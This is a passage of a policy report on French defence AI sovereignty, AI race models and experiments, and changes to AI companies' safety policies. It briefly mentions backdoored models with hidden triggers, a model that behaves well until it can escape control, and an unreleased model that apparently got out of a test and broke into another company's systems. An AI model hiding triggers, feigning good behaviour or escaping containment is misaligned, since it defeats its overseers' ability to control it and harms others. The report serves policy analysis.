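| Model weights | Mistral's models on French machines | Mistral, by ending the licence, or a foreign owner of Mistral | Probably not before the agreement ends in late 2028 |
| Training data | Military recordings in the ministry's hands; general training data with Mistral | Nobody, for the military data | Only when Mistral or the ministry trains a new base model |
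| Staff | AMIAD's engineers and Mistral's | Employers who pay better | Gradually |
| Model updates | New models from Mistral | Mistral, through failure, sale or a change of priorities | Within months for cyber work, later for office work |

France's deepest dependence on foreign technology is in chips. Its atomic energy commission simulates nuclear weapons on a computer with Nvidia processors, according to insideHPC's *Eviden Delivers 104 PFLOPS Nvidia Powered EXA1 HE Supercomputer for CEA* (2024). The French company Eviden built that machine and will also build Alice Recoque, a €554 million public supercomputer with AMD processors, according to insideHPC's *AMD and Eviden to Build €554 France-Based Exascale Supercomputer* (2025). France has probably concluded that no adequate European alternative exists, since it uses American chips even to support its nuclear deterrent.

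In the 1960s, American officials held back licences for large computers that France's atomic energy commission wanted for its weapons programme, and President de Gaulle's government responded with a plan for a French computer industry. A repeat looks unlikely, since even the Biden administration's worldwide chip quotas exempted France as a close partner. A new refusal would also take time to do harm, because Asgard's existing chips would keep working. The ministry is aware of its dependence on American chips, and when it ordered Asgard it announced an industrial plan for later supercomputers that would include research on new computer designs.

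France is most secure in its ability to keep using a model it already has. With a copy of the weights on an isolated machine, the armed forces can run a model without connecting to Mistral, and no foreign government could switch it off remotely as Anthropic switched off Fable 5. The remaining risk is legal and commercial. Nobody has disclosed whether the ministry may keep using the models after the agreement expires. French civil ministries have a looser arrangement, a trial of Mistral's proprietary models until June 2026 under the French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025).

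If Mistral failed, AMIAD could keep running and adapting the last model it received, but its 300 staff, who are also responsible for hundreds of other projects, could hardly train a competitive successor. A two-year-old model can still translate a manual, but one that defends networks against attacks that use newer models could be out of date within months. France can therefore stay independent through a crisis, but its independence is much weaker over a decade.

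### Britain, South Korea and Ukraine

Britain accepts more dependence on American suppliers. In September 2025 its Ministry of Defence announced a partnership that could give the American software company Palantir up to £750 million of work over five years, or about €170 million a year. The ministry signed a £400 million cloud contract with Google the same month. British forces get mature products quickly, but a decision in Washington could affect several layers of their technology at once. The suppliers can reduce that risk by keeping data and staff in Britain, but they remain subject to American law wherever their servers are.

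South Korea has gone further than France in paying for models directly. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to develop national models, supporting them with about 530 billion won (€330 million) and aiming for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. The programme is civilian, but *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a Chatham House study, presents South Korea as a leading example of a state that draws its technology companies into military production, a practice it developed because of the threat from North Korea.

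The South Korean ministry also had to decide how independent a national model must be. In January 2026 it dropped the team led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because its model used a component that Alibaba had trained. Naver could have kept running that component without Alibaba's permission, but the ministry also wanted proof that Koreans could build the whole model themselves. The ministry still relies on foreign chips and has agreed to buy more than 50,000 from Nvidia, over 30 times the number added to Jean Zay in 2025.

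Ukraine chose the cheapest route to a national language model, building on an existing model instead of paying to train a base model. In December 2025 its digital ministry and the telecoms company Kyivstar picked Google's open-weight Gemma, which Ukrainians can adapt to their language and run on their own machines. If Google stopped releasing such models, Ukraine could switch to another developer's.

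Some governments want control over only one layer of the AI stack. The Dutch defence ministry announced in April 2026 that it would build its own cloud for state secrets, and Japan subsidises domestic cloud capacity while building on its strengths in chip manufacturing, as Bego reports. A state with its own classified cloud can change models later, so a small state may do better to acquire a cloud before a model.

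### The case for paying more

A model under national control keeps working if an ally turns hostile during a war, which Europeans have reason to fear. During negotiations over minerals in February 2025, the Trump administration threatened to end Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network, and soon afterwards it had an American company suspend Ukraine's access to satellite images. Bego cites a poll from March 2026 in which 86 per cent of Europeans thought Washington might suddenly restrict their access to important technology. But a national model protects only part of an armed force from this risk. Several European air forces fly American F-35s, which need American software support, and some military dependencies could take more than a decade to replace.

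Secrecy is a good reason for France to own the data centre. American law can compel an American cloud company to hand over data that it stores abroad, and France could not put "spécial France" material in such a cloud. Secrecy is a weaker reason for France to build its own model, since the ministry could run a downloaded American or Chinese model on Asgard without sending anything out, though it would still have to trust the developer. Someone could train a model to behave badly when its input contains a particular phrase, and testers have no reliable way to find every hidden trigger. Knowing who trained the model, and on what data, reduces that risk.

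National models can also give a government more bargaining power. A ministry with a workable alternative can reject a supplier's price or conditions and decide for itself how much autonomy a weapon should have. Torsten Reil, co-founder of the German defence company Helsing, has argued that Europe should control the ethics of its systems as well as the technology. Europe also has leverage through the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that every producer of the most advanced chips needs. In 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, citing European strategic autonomy. If Washington restricts chips, Europeans could threaten to restrict these machines in return, though Washington already influences where ASML may sell.

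National models cost more or perform worse than the alternatives, a disadvantage Bego calls a "sovereignty premium". Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about seven months, which gives a rough idea of the premium's size. Any government can download those models, so a national model performs better only if it trails the frontier by less. Mistral's public models have generally ranked below the best Chinese open-weight ones, which suggests a gap of more than seven months. The gap in military use could be smaller or larger, because fine-tuning on French data may matter more than general ability and nobody has published results for the versions the armed forces use.

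Duplication adds to the cost of national models. If every European state trained its own, each would collect similar data and compete for the same engineers, and none would have enough compute. Bego identifies fragmentation as a major obstacle for Europe's defence and technology industries. A joint European model would avoid some of this waste, but each state would depend on its partners. Such a model would suit tasks that do not involve national secrets.

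Countries benefit most from a modest form of independence, with a classified data centre, a stored copy of a good model and people who can adapt it. Training a base model is harder to justify on military grounds alone. France has a better case than most countries for supporting one, because Mistral already has commercial customers who share the cost.

### How defence money could add competitors

Bego argues that defence spending could turn a race between two countries into a race among many. Armed forces are early customers who care less about price. Engineers and investors gather around the companies that supply them, and some of what those companies develop then finds civilian uses, as happened in Silicon Valley during the Cold War. Governments that distrust foreign suppliers keep buying from domestic ones even when their products are worse, which gives them time to improve.

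She finds early signs of this in Europe. EU countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double what they spent a decade earlier, and by some estimates venture investment in European AI with both civilian and military uses grew by around 80 per cent in a year. Countries at war can also gain because their manufacturers can test weapons in combat and change them quickly. According to several reports, this is why Ukrainian drones routinely outperform Western ones. Eutelsat, a European satellite company that had struggled against Starlink, won new orders in 2025 from customers who considered it politically safer.

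A fall in AI share prices could help the newcomers too. If investors lost faith in expensive frontier models, Bego expects money to move towards cheaper open ones, and newcomers could hire engineers and acquire unused computing capacity at low prices. She admits that established companies might instead buy their weaker rivals.

Given the sums involved, Bego's scenario is more convincing for applications than for frontier models. American companies attracted about 75 per cent of the world's venture investment in AI in 2025, compared with 6 per cent for the EU. The largest US technology companies spent at least $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year, several hundred times the French defence AI budget for 2026. ASML's investment in Mistral alone was more than three times that budget. Bego treats developing frontier models, spreading them through the economy and finding new uses for them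 as separate races, and expects smaller countries to do better in the last two. She calls her conclusions speculative.

Defence money can thus produce many more suppliers of military AI without producing a developer comparable to OpenAI. These suppliers would still change the competition. A state that makes drones can use a small model to threaten a neighbour, and a state that sells AI without safeguards can attract buyers whom more careful suppliers turn away. Bego names Russia as a possible seller.

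### Testing a national model

More developers could mean less thorough testing. Each developer has to build its own tests, and a government that has presented its national model as vital to security will find it embarrassing to delay or withdraw the model. Bego warns that when a state and its AI companies depend on each other, both may feel pressure to remove safeguards. Theorists of AI races disagree about how an extra competitor affects risk, but this danger arises even without a close rival, because the government is the developer's sponsor, its main customer and sometimes its only inspector.

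Some of that pressure comes from French politics. Senators who studied drone warfare judged the effort behind AMIAD, Asgard and Pendragon (a robotic combat unit planned for 2027) to be insufficient, according to Theatrum Belli's *Guerre des drones des sénateurs alertent sur l'urgence d'un sursaut stratégique*. This criticism gives AMIAD a political reason to deliver quickly, though it does not show that anyone skipped a test.

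A state that holds the weights can also inspect a model more closely than an ordinary customer can. Its testers can examine how the model processes an input, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and repeat a test on the exact version troops will use. A copy on an isolated machine doesn't change until someone installs a new one, so the results stay valid. But Mistral cannot watch for misuse or correct a fault remotely, so the ministry has to find problems itself or carry Mistral's corrections in by hand.

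France's defence AI agency, AMIAD, is responsible for drawing up policy on how to evaluate the performance, security and reliability of AI, particularly in weapons and rapid decision-making. The ministry promises AI that is trustworthy, ethical and secure, but its public description of this work contains no pass mark, testing method or rule on who may stop a deployment. These may exist but be classified. The ministry has designated defence AI an essential security interest and wants to control its whole life cycle, from design to use, according to AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle l'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*. That control would allow thorough inspection, but it also gives the ministry a reason to keep the results secret.

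France opposes fully autonomous lethal weapons but uses systems with some autonomy under human control. Unlike the Pentagon's directive, this position does not cover testing. Human control does not ensure that the software works, and a gunner who trusts a faulty prediction will still miss a drone.

Civilian AI laws place few checks on military models. The EU's AI Act exempts systems made exclusively for military or national security purposes. It still applies to the general-purpose models that Mistral sells to companies, so France's defence ministry may start from a base model that has undergone some civilian checks. Those checks would not cover how the model behaves after training on military data. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a similar exemption for systems used only for defence.

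Britain publishes more of its internal rules. A defence ministry directive of November 2024, JSP 936, requires teams to assess an AI system's risks throughout its life and makes senior officers responsible for overseeing this. Britain does not own a frontier model, but its AI Security Institute tests American ones before release. The institute relies on the companies' cooperation, and its access does not guarantee that British users can get the models, as they discovered in June. In Ukraine, permissive rules let developers test new systems at the front. Troops there find out quickly whether a drone works under jamming, but they and nearby civilians are put at risk when it does not.

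AMIAD's structure deserves more scrutiny than France's choice of supplier. The agency builds AI, helps put it into service and writes the policy for evaluating it, all under the same minister. The US Congress made the Pentagon's testing office independent of the services to avoid this conflict of interest. France could let a body outside AMIAD test Mistral's models on Asgard and report to parliament in closed session. This would use the access that national control provides without exposing military data.

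## Race models and an experiment on safety

The last step in the race argument is that time spent on safety lets a rival take the lead. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of this step. These models can show the conditions under which competition makes developers less careful, but not whether governments actually behave this way.

### The 2013 model and its equilibrium

Most later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper published at Oxford. It models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

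A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e. The number e, called enmity in the paper, measures how much each team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The range μ determines how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. Skipping precautions often decides the race when μ is small, but seldom does when μ is large, because the teams then differ so much in ability.

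The simplest case is the one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since all teams are in the same position, they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. The aim is to find the Nash equilibrium, the level of s from which no team gains by moving alone. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

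1. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind its best rival. Its capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width μ, so the chance of this is ε/μ, however many rivals there are.
2. When the cut does change the result, the team expects s from its own win instead of s(1 − e) from the rival's. The difference is se, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
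3. The cut does harm if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, because its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives the paper's formula, s = μ/(ne). Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take full precautions whenever μ is at least ne. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent probability of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives 80 per cent.

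All the teams would do better if they could agree to be careful. With two teams at a safety level of 0.5, each expects a payoff of 0.25, and with both at full safety each would expect 0.5. But at full safety either team gains by cutting its precautions a little, and the other then does the same, until both are back at 0.5. Reducing enmity can also solve the problem. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, two teams choose full safety without an agreement.

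### Information, leads and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own, it chooses a safety level of c/(ne − e + 1), again capped at 1. Strong teams then tend to take more precautions than weak ones.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

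The table gives the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas when e = 1.

| Teams | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its position in the race chooses one level of caution for every possible position. If it learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to take more risk. The effect is largest in the third row, where two teams would take full precautions if uninformed but not if informed.

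Adding teams always increases the danger when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, or know everyone's. It can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the probability of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

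The hope that American chip controls could allow more time for safety work rests on the theory that a large lead makes the winner safer, because the leader uses all of that lead to take precautions.

### When high risk ends the race

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once and the race has a finish line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops both assumptions. Two firms earn profits throughout and can change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle, but beyond that point a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits.

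A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Take the simplest version, in which the danger beyond the safety level is a constant rate λ, and suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both slow from full speed to g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing at its expense. Comparing these costs with λ gives three cases:

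- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), even a joint slowdown costs more than the danger it avoids, and the firms race.
- If λ is between the two costs, each firm does best by doing what the other does, so both racing and pacing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, slowing down pays even against a rival at full speed, and permanent racing is no longer stable.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. High risk can therefore end a race between selfish firms without an agreement. The firms in the model care only about lost profits, and would slow down more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they model companies.

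In the middle case, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race for ever if they catch each other cheating. But a firm that can hide new capabilities can build a lead before its rival responds, so pacing survives only if firms detect cheating quickly enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a related model in which firms decide when to stop. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other stops. If they cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will give up first.

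These results seem to contradict the 2013 finding that knowledge is dangerous. But teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that meet repeatedly can use it to reward restraint and punish cheating. Governments also make these decisions repeatedly, so the newer results are probably the better guide for them, provided they can verify what a rival is doing.

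### Where the incentive to race comes from

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides the pressure to race into parts. In its model, three AI companies pass through a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one company destroys the value of all three.

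Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company will accept it. With N companies, the answer is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here r is the monthly discount rate, which makes later profits worth less, κ is the effect of an earlier finish on the odds of winning the market, and π is that prize's share of the industry's final value. In Gan's main example, the required reduction is about 8.3 per cent a month, made up as follows:

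- 0.25 points come from discounting.
- 0.5 points arise because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
- 7.5 points come from the contest to finish ahead of the others.

A common rule for all three companies would leave only the first part. Without a common rule, the companies finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. The rule that maximises their joint profits would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the probability to 6 per cent.

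The contest looks dominant in Gan's example partly because of the assumptions he chose. He set κ so that the companies would spend half of their compute on capability research, and took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The contest's share of the risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 per cent. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, those figures fall to 69 and 20 per cent. The division of the gap into parts is therefore more reliable than the estimated size of each part.

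More companies make the race more dangerous in Gan's example too. The probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Here he assumes that the total danger at any given speed is fixed and shared among the companies, however many there are. If each company adds its own danger instead, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

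Gan also tests what one company can achieve alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three companies.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every company published its research findings immediately, all would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Real open-weight releases fall well short of this, since a company can use a new method for months before it publishes a model and can keep the method secret. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the same findings.

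### Can a safer technology make a race worse?

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled countries racing to use a risky technology. Countries in the model can learn more by waiting. In such a race, making the technology safer weakens the reason to wait, so countries may use it earlier and lose some of the benefit.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, making a technology less dangerous can even make disaster more likely. In the example with boundaries at 0.5 and 1, suppose the danger is 1.1. Racing is not stable, and two firms that start level with safety can pace without any risk. If engineers reduce the danger to 0.4, permanent pacing is no longer stable and the firms race. The probability of disaster is then 33 per cent after one unit of time and 55 per cent after two.

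The perverse result comes from making the technology less dangerous without helping safety keep up with capability. Faster progress in safety does not backfire in this way. It raises g, which means pacing requires less sacrifice and is easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also find that, if danger rises steadily as capability moves further ahead of safety, a race is still possible even when safety research is nearly as fast as development.

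In Gan's model, safety improvements lower the probability of catastrophe, but companies offset part of the gain by speeding up. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the probability falls from 75 to 66 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the companies kept their pace. If every company raises the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability falls to about 54 per cent. The same increase under a common rule on speed would reduce it to about 4 per cent.

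### Could self-interest produce a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that might build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically relevant field. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of losing control if it wins, or pauses to remove the risk. A safe win is worth 1. If control is lost, both states suffer a loss of C, which can be much larger than 1 because losing control could mean human extinction.

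Take two equally capable states in a contest where the winner takes everything, with the paper's low setting for technological uncertainty (0.1). A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. Solving the paper's formulas for C gives these results:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races | Result |
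|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race | Race | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause | Race | Each copies the other |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on trust, because each state will pause if it expects the other to. Talk of a race could do the most damage in this range, because a leader who promises to win gives the rival a reason to expect racing. Outside this range, such talk doesn't change either state's best choice.

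Greater uncertainty makes restraint easier. Doubling it lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a less certain advantage. A smaller prize for the winner also lowers both boundaries.

A lead has mixed effects. Suppose one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. That state will pause once C exceeds about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The state behind keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because the leader's caution improves its chance of winning. Chip controls that widen the American lead could therefore make the United States more careful and China less so.

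When both states pause, the formulas still give one of them a safe win, so pausing is closer to a slower and perfectly safe race than to a moratorium. A real moratorium would also postpone the benefits, which might make it less attractive.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would be highly damaging, citing expert letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since late 2023. Most of that evidence predates the second Trump administration, whose 2026 military orders favoured speed. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it is safe.

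### An experiment with 338 participants

People do not always behave like the players in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people on the recruitment website Prolific to play rival technology companies. They recruited 471 participants and analysed the choices of 338, 44 per cent of whom were South African. Each participant received £2 and could earn up to £5 more.

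In every round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Two Safe choices earned each player 1 unit, and two Unsafe choices earned each 2. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2. If the players tied, they shared the prize.

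Only a player who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices and reached its maximum if the player chose Unsafe every time. The researchers varied only this maximum. The table also shows what each of two players could expect to earn over nine rounds, the average length under these rules, if both always made the same choice.

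| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 | Expected units if both always play Safe | Expected units if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. They found practically no difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

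The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But it faced little dilemma, because two players who always chose Unsafe would earn slightly more than two who always chose Safe.

The lack of a difference between 60 and 90 per cent risk fits poorly with the theory that high enough risk ends a race. But the experiment is not a clean test of that theory, because players could still gain a lot by choosing Unsafe occasionally. At 90 per cent, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who always chose Safe would expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. Participants may have been trying to get just far enough ahead, like the teams in the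 2013 model.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In the simpler analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. This is consistent with a security dilemma, but in the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall, the comparable effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

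The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. In the fullest analysis, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the researchers leave out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is that those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The estimate for all situations combined also links being further ahead with choosing Unsafe, but it is small and uncertain.

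Fernández Domingos and Han say that they had not planned these analyses and that the results do not establish cause and effect. Players usually fall behind because they have chosen Safe more often than their rival, so the effect of their position in the race is hard to separate from the effect of their earlier habits. The experiment gives stronger support to the claim that people copy a rival's risks than to the claim that falling behind makes them reckless.

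### From teams and players to governments

In the models a disaster ruins everyone, as a loss of control over superintelligence might, whereas in the experiment only the reckless player suffers. The experiment is closer to the case of an army that fields an unreliable targeting system, except that such a system can also harm civilians. The risk that its own forces will fail gives a government a reason to test a drone, which warnings about a shared catastrophe do not.

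Governments may also misjudge the danger. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, both states know the cost of losing control, C, and agree on it. Suppose instead that two equal states disagree, with one putting C at 1 and the other at 5. The more optimistic state races whatever the other does, and the other, which would otherwise have paused, then does better by racing too.

States may also misjudge each other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that assumes China is bent on racing could start the race it fears,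 because in the middle range of C each state does what it expects the other to do.

All of these models assume that safety puts a team at a disadvantage in the race. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one reader of the 2013 paper objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective at all. Scharre makes a similar argument about weapons testing. To see how much this could matter, suppose that each unit of safety in the 2013 model also adds k to a team's performance, so that the net loss is 1 − k. Equilibrium safety becomes μ/(ne(1 − k)), still capped at 1. With μ = 1, e = 1 and k = 0.5, two teams choose full safety instead of 0.5, and five choose 0.4 instead of 0.2. If k reaches 1, competition stops reducing safety because safety no longer lowers performance.

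The value of k differs between kinds of safety work. It is probably high for test and evaluation, because a drone that fails under jamming loses battles. It may be negative for a safeguard that makes a model refuse a commander's request. For alignment research, k is harder to estimate. A model that misunderstands its instructions is less useful, but one that behaves well until it can escape control would perform perfectly until then. Even where safety work improves performance, officials have to believe that it does, and the Pentagon cut its testing office while trying to field weapons faster.

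Finally, Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that officials and parties inside each country pursue their own aims, and that a four-year election cycle can reward decisions that harm the country later. In January the Pentagon issued an order to hurry, and days later a rule opened the way for H200 sales to China. These do not look like the moves of a single player trying to win. Models that treat two states as single rational players are therefore better at showing which incentives would favour restraint than at predicting what Washington or Beijing will do.

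Companies within each country also compete with one another. The three companies in Gan's model race even without a foreign rival, so an understanding between the United States and China would not by itself remove the pressure on American developers. A government can impose a common rule on companies within its borders, but nobody can impose one on rival governments. The main difficulty with a domestic rule is that foreign companies would not have to obey it.

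## AI companies' safety commitments and tests, 2023 to 2026

In most race models, a developer takes more risk when rivals are close behind. The safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI provide a partial test of this prediction, because both companies have published the conditions under which they would delay an AI model and dated their revisions. Each has loosened at least one promise because of what rivals might do. But OpenAI halted some of its training in 2026, after an unreleased model got out of a test and broke into another company's systems.

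### What the companies changed

Anthropic sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that reaches a specified ability, such as helping someone with basic technical training make biological weapons, needs the safeguards of a higher level. OpenAI rates models "High" or "Critical" in areas such as cyberattacks. The table lists the main changes to both systems and the reasons the companies gave at the time.

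| Date | Change | Effect on safety work | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first policy, with a promise to pause | More | To force itself to prepare safeguards and encourage others to do the same |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first framework | More | Research on catastrophic risk had fallen far short |
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests every six months instead of every three | Less often | To avoid rushed, poorer tests |
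| March 2025 | Anthropic adds danger thresholds but stops promising to design the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds research on models that replicate themselves or hide abilities, stops tracking persuasion, and adds a clause on rivals | Mixed | More frequent releases and more developers at the frontier |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves its ASL-3 security must stop | Less | The dangers at that level do not depend on such thefts |
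| May 2025 | Anthropic puts ASL-3 safeguards into use | More | Precaution, because tests could not settle whether models had crossed a threshold |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause and adds regular risk reports | Less restraint, more disclosure | One company cannot control the risk from all the others |
| April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that it remains free to pause | Slightly more | Readers had found the wording unclear |
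| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and new controls | More | A break-in by one model and the cyber abilities of another |

Most of the Anthropic entries come from the history on Anthropic's website (2026), and the first OpenAI entry comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The companies openly cited competition only for the changes of April 2025 and February 2026. They gave technical reasons for the other reductions. Those reasons may be sincere, but a company under pressure would also find them easier to publish.

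### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. The last version before the rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), set out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. It would first look for a quicker measure that gave the same protection. If none existed, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the model's parameters if it could not protect them from theft. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

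Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced these rules on 24 February 2026. The table compares the main provisions.

| Question | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When does Anthropic promise to hold back training? | When a model in training matches one that needs ASL-3 security and the security is not ready | When it has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead, or when every rival with such a model has stronger safeguards |
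| What if a rival goes ahead without safeguards? | Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but would admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic follows its own plan, and explains in a report if the comparison with rivals influenced its decision |
| What safeguards do stronger models need? | Standards for each level, some still unwritten | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, recommended to the whole industry |
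| What does it publish? | Summaries of its test and safeguard reports when it releases a model | Risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals |
| Who checks from outside? | A reviewer of procedure, about once a year | The same, plus experts who review some of the risk reports |

The answer on rivals in the 2025 column comes from a footnote that treated a reckless rival as a possible exception, so Anthropic's old promise was never as firm as its summary suggested. In 2026 Anthropic considered such rivals likely and planned for them. It admitted that none had yet put it under pressure, so it loosened the promise in anticipation.

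The new promises to delay also cover fewer dangers. Both apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If a model could help an expert team design a new biological weapon but could not speed up AI progress that much, Anthropic promises to apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, but it no longer promises to delay the model if those safeguards are not enough.

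Anthropic's promise to delay highly capable models is strongest when the company is well ahead and lapses when it loses a significant lead, so its customers and the public cannot rely on a delay in a close race. Supporters of chip controls similarly hope that a leading country will use its lead to work on safety.

In its defence, Anthropic cites a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately produce a result that all would prefer to avoid. It writes that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. This argument is plausible when a rival is about to overtake, but it is a less convincing reason to give up the promise before then, because the old footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in that situation.

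In return, outsiders learn more. If Anthropic argues that its models add little to a risk others already create, it must describe its rivals' safeguards, and both its board and the independent trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report. The policy requires outside review only when the public report on a highly capable model leaves out a lot. Reviewers then get an almost complete copy and have 30 days to comment in public. Anthropic could still publish a report admitting a high risk and carry on.

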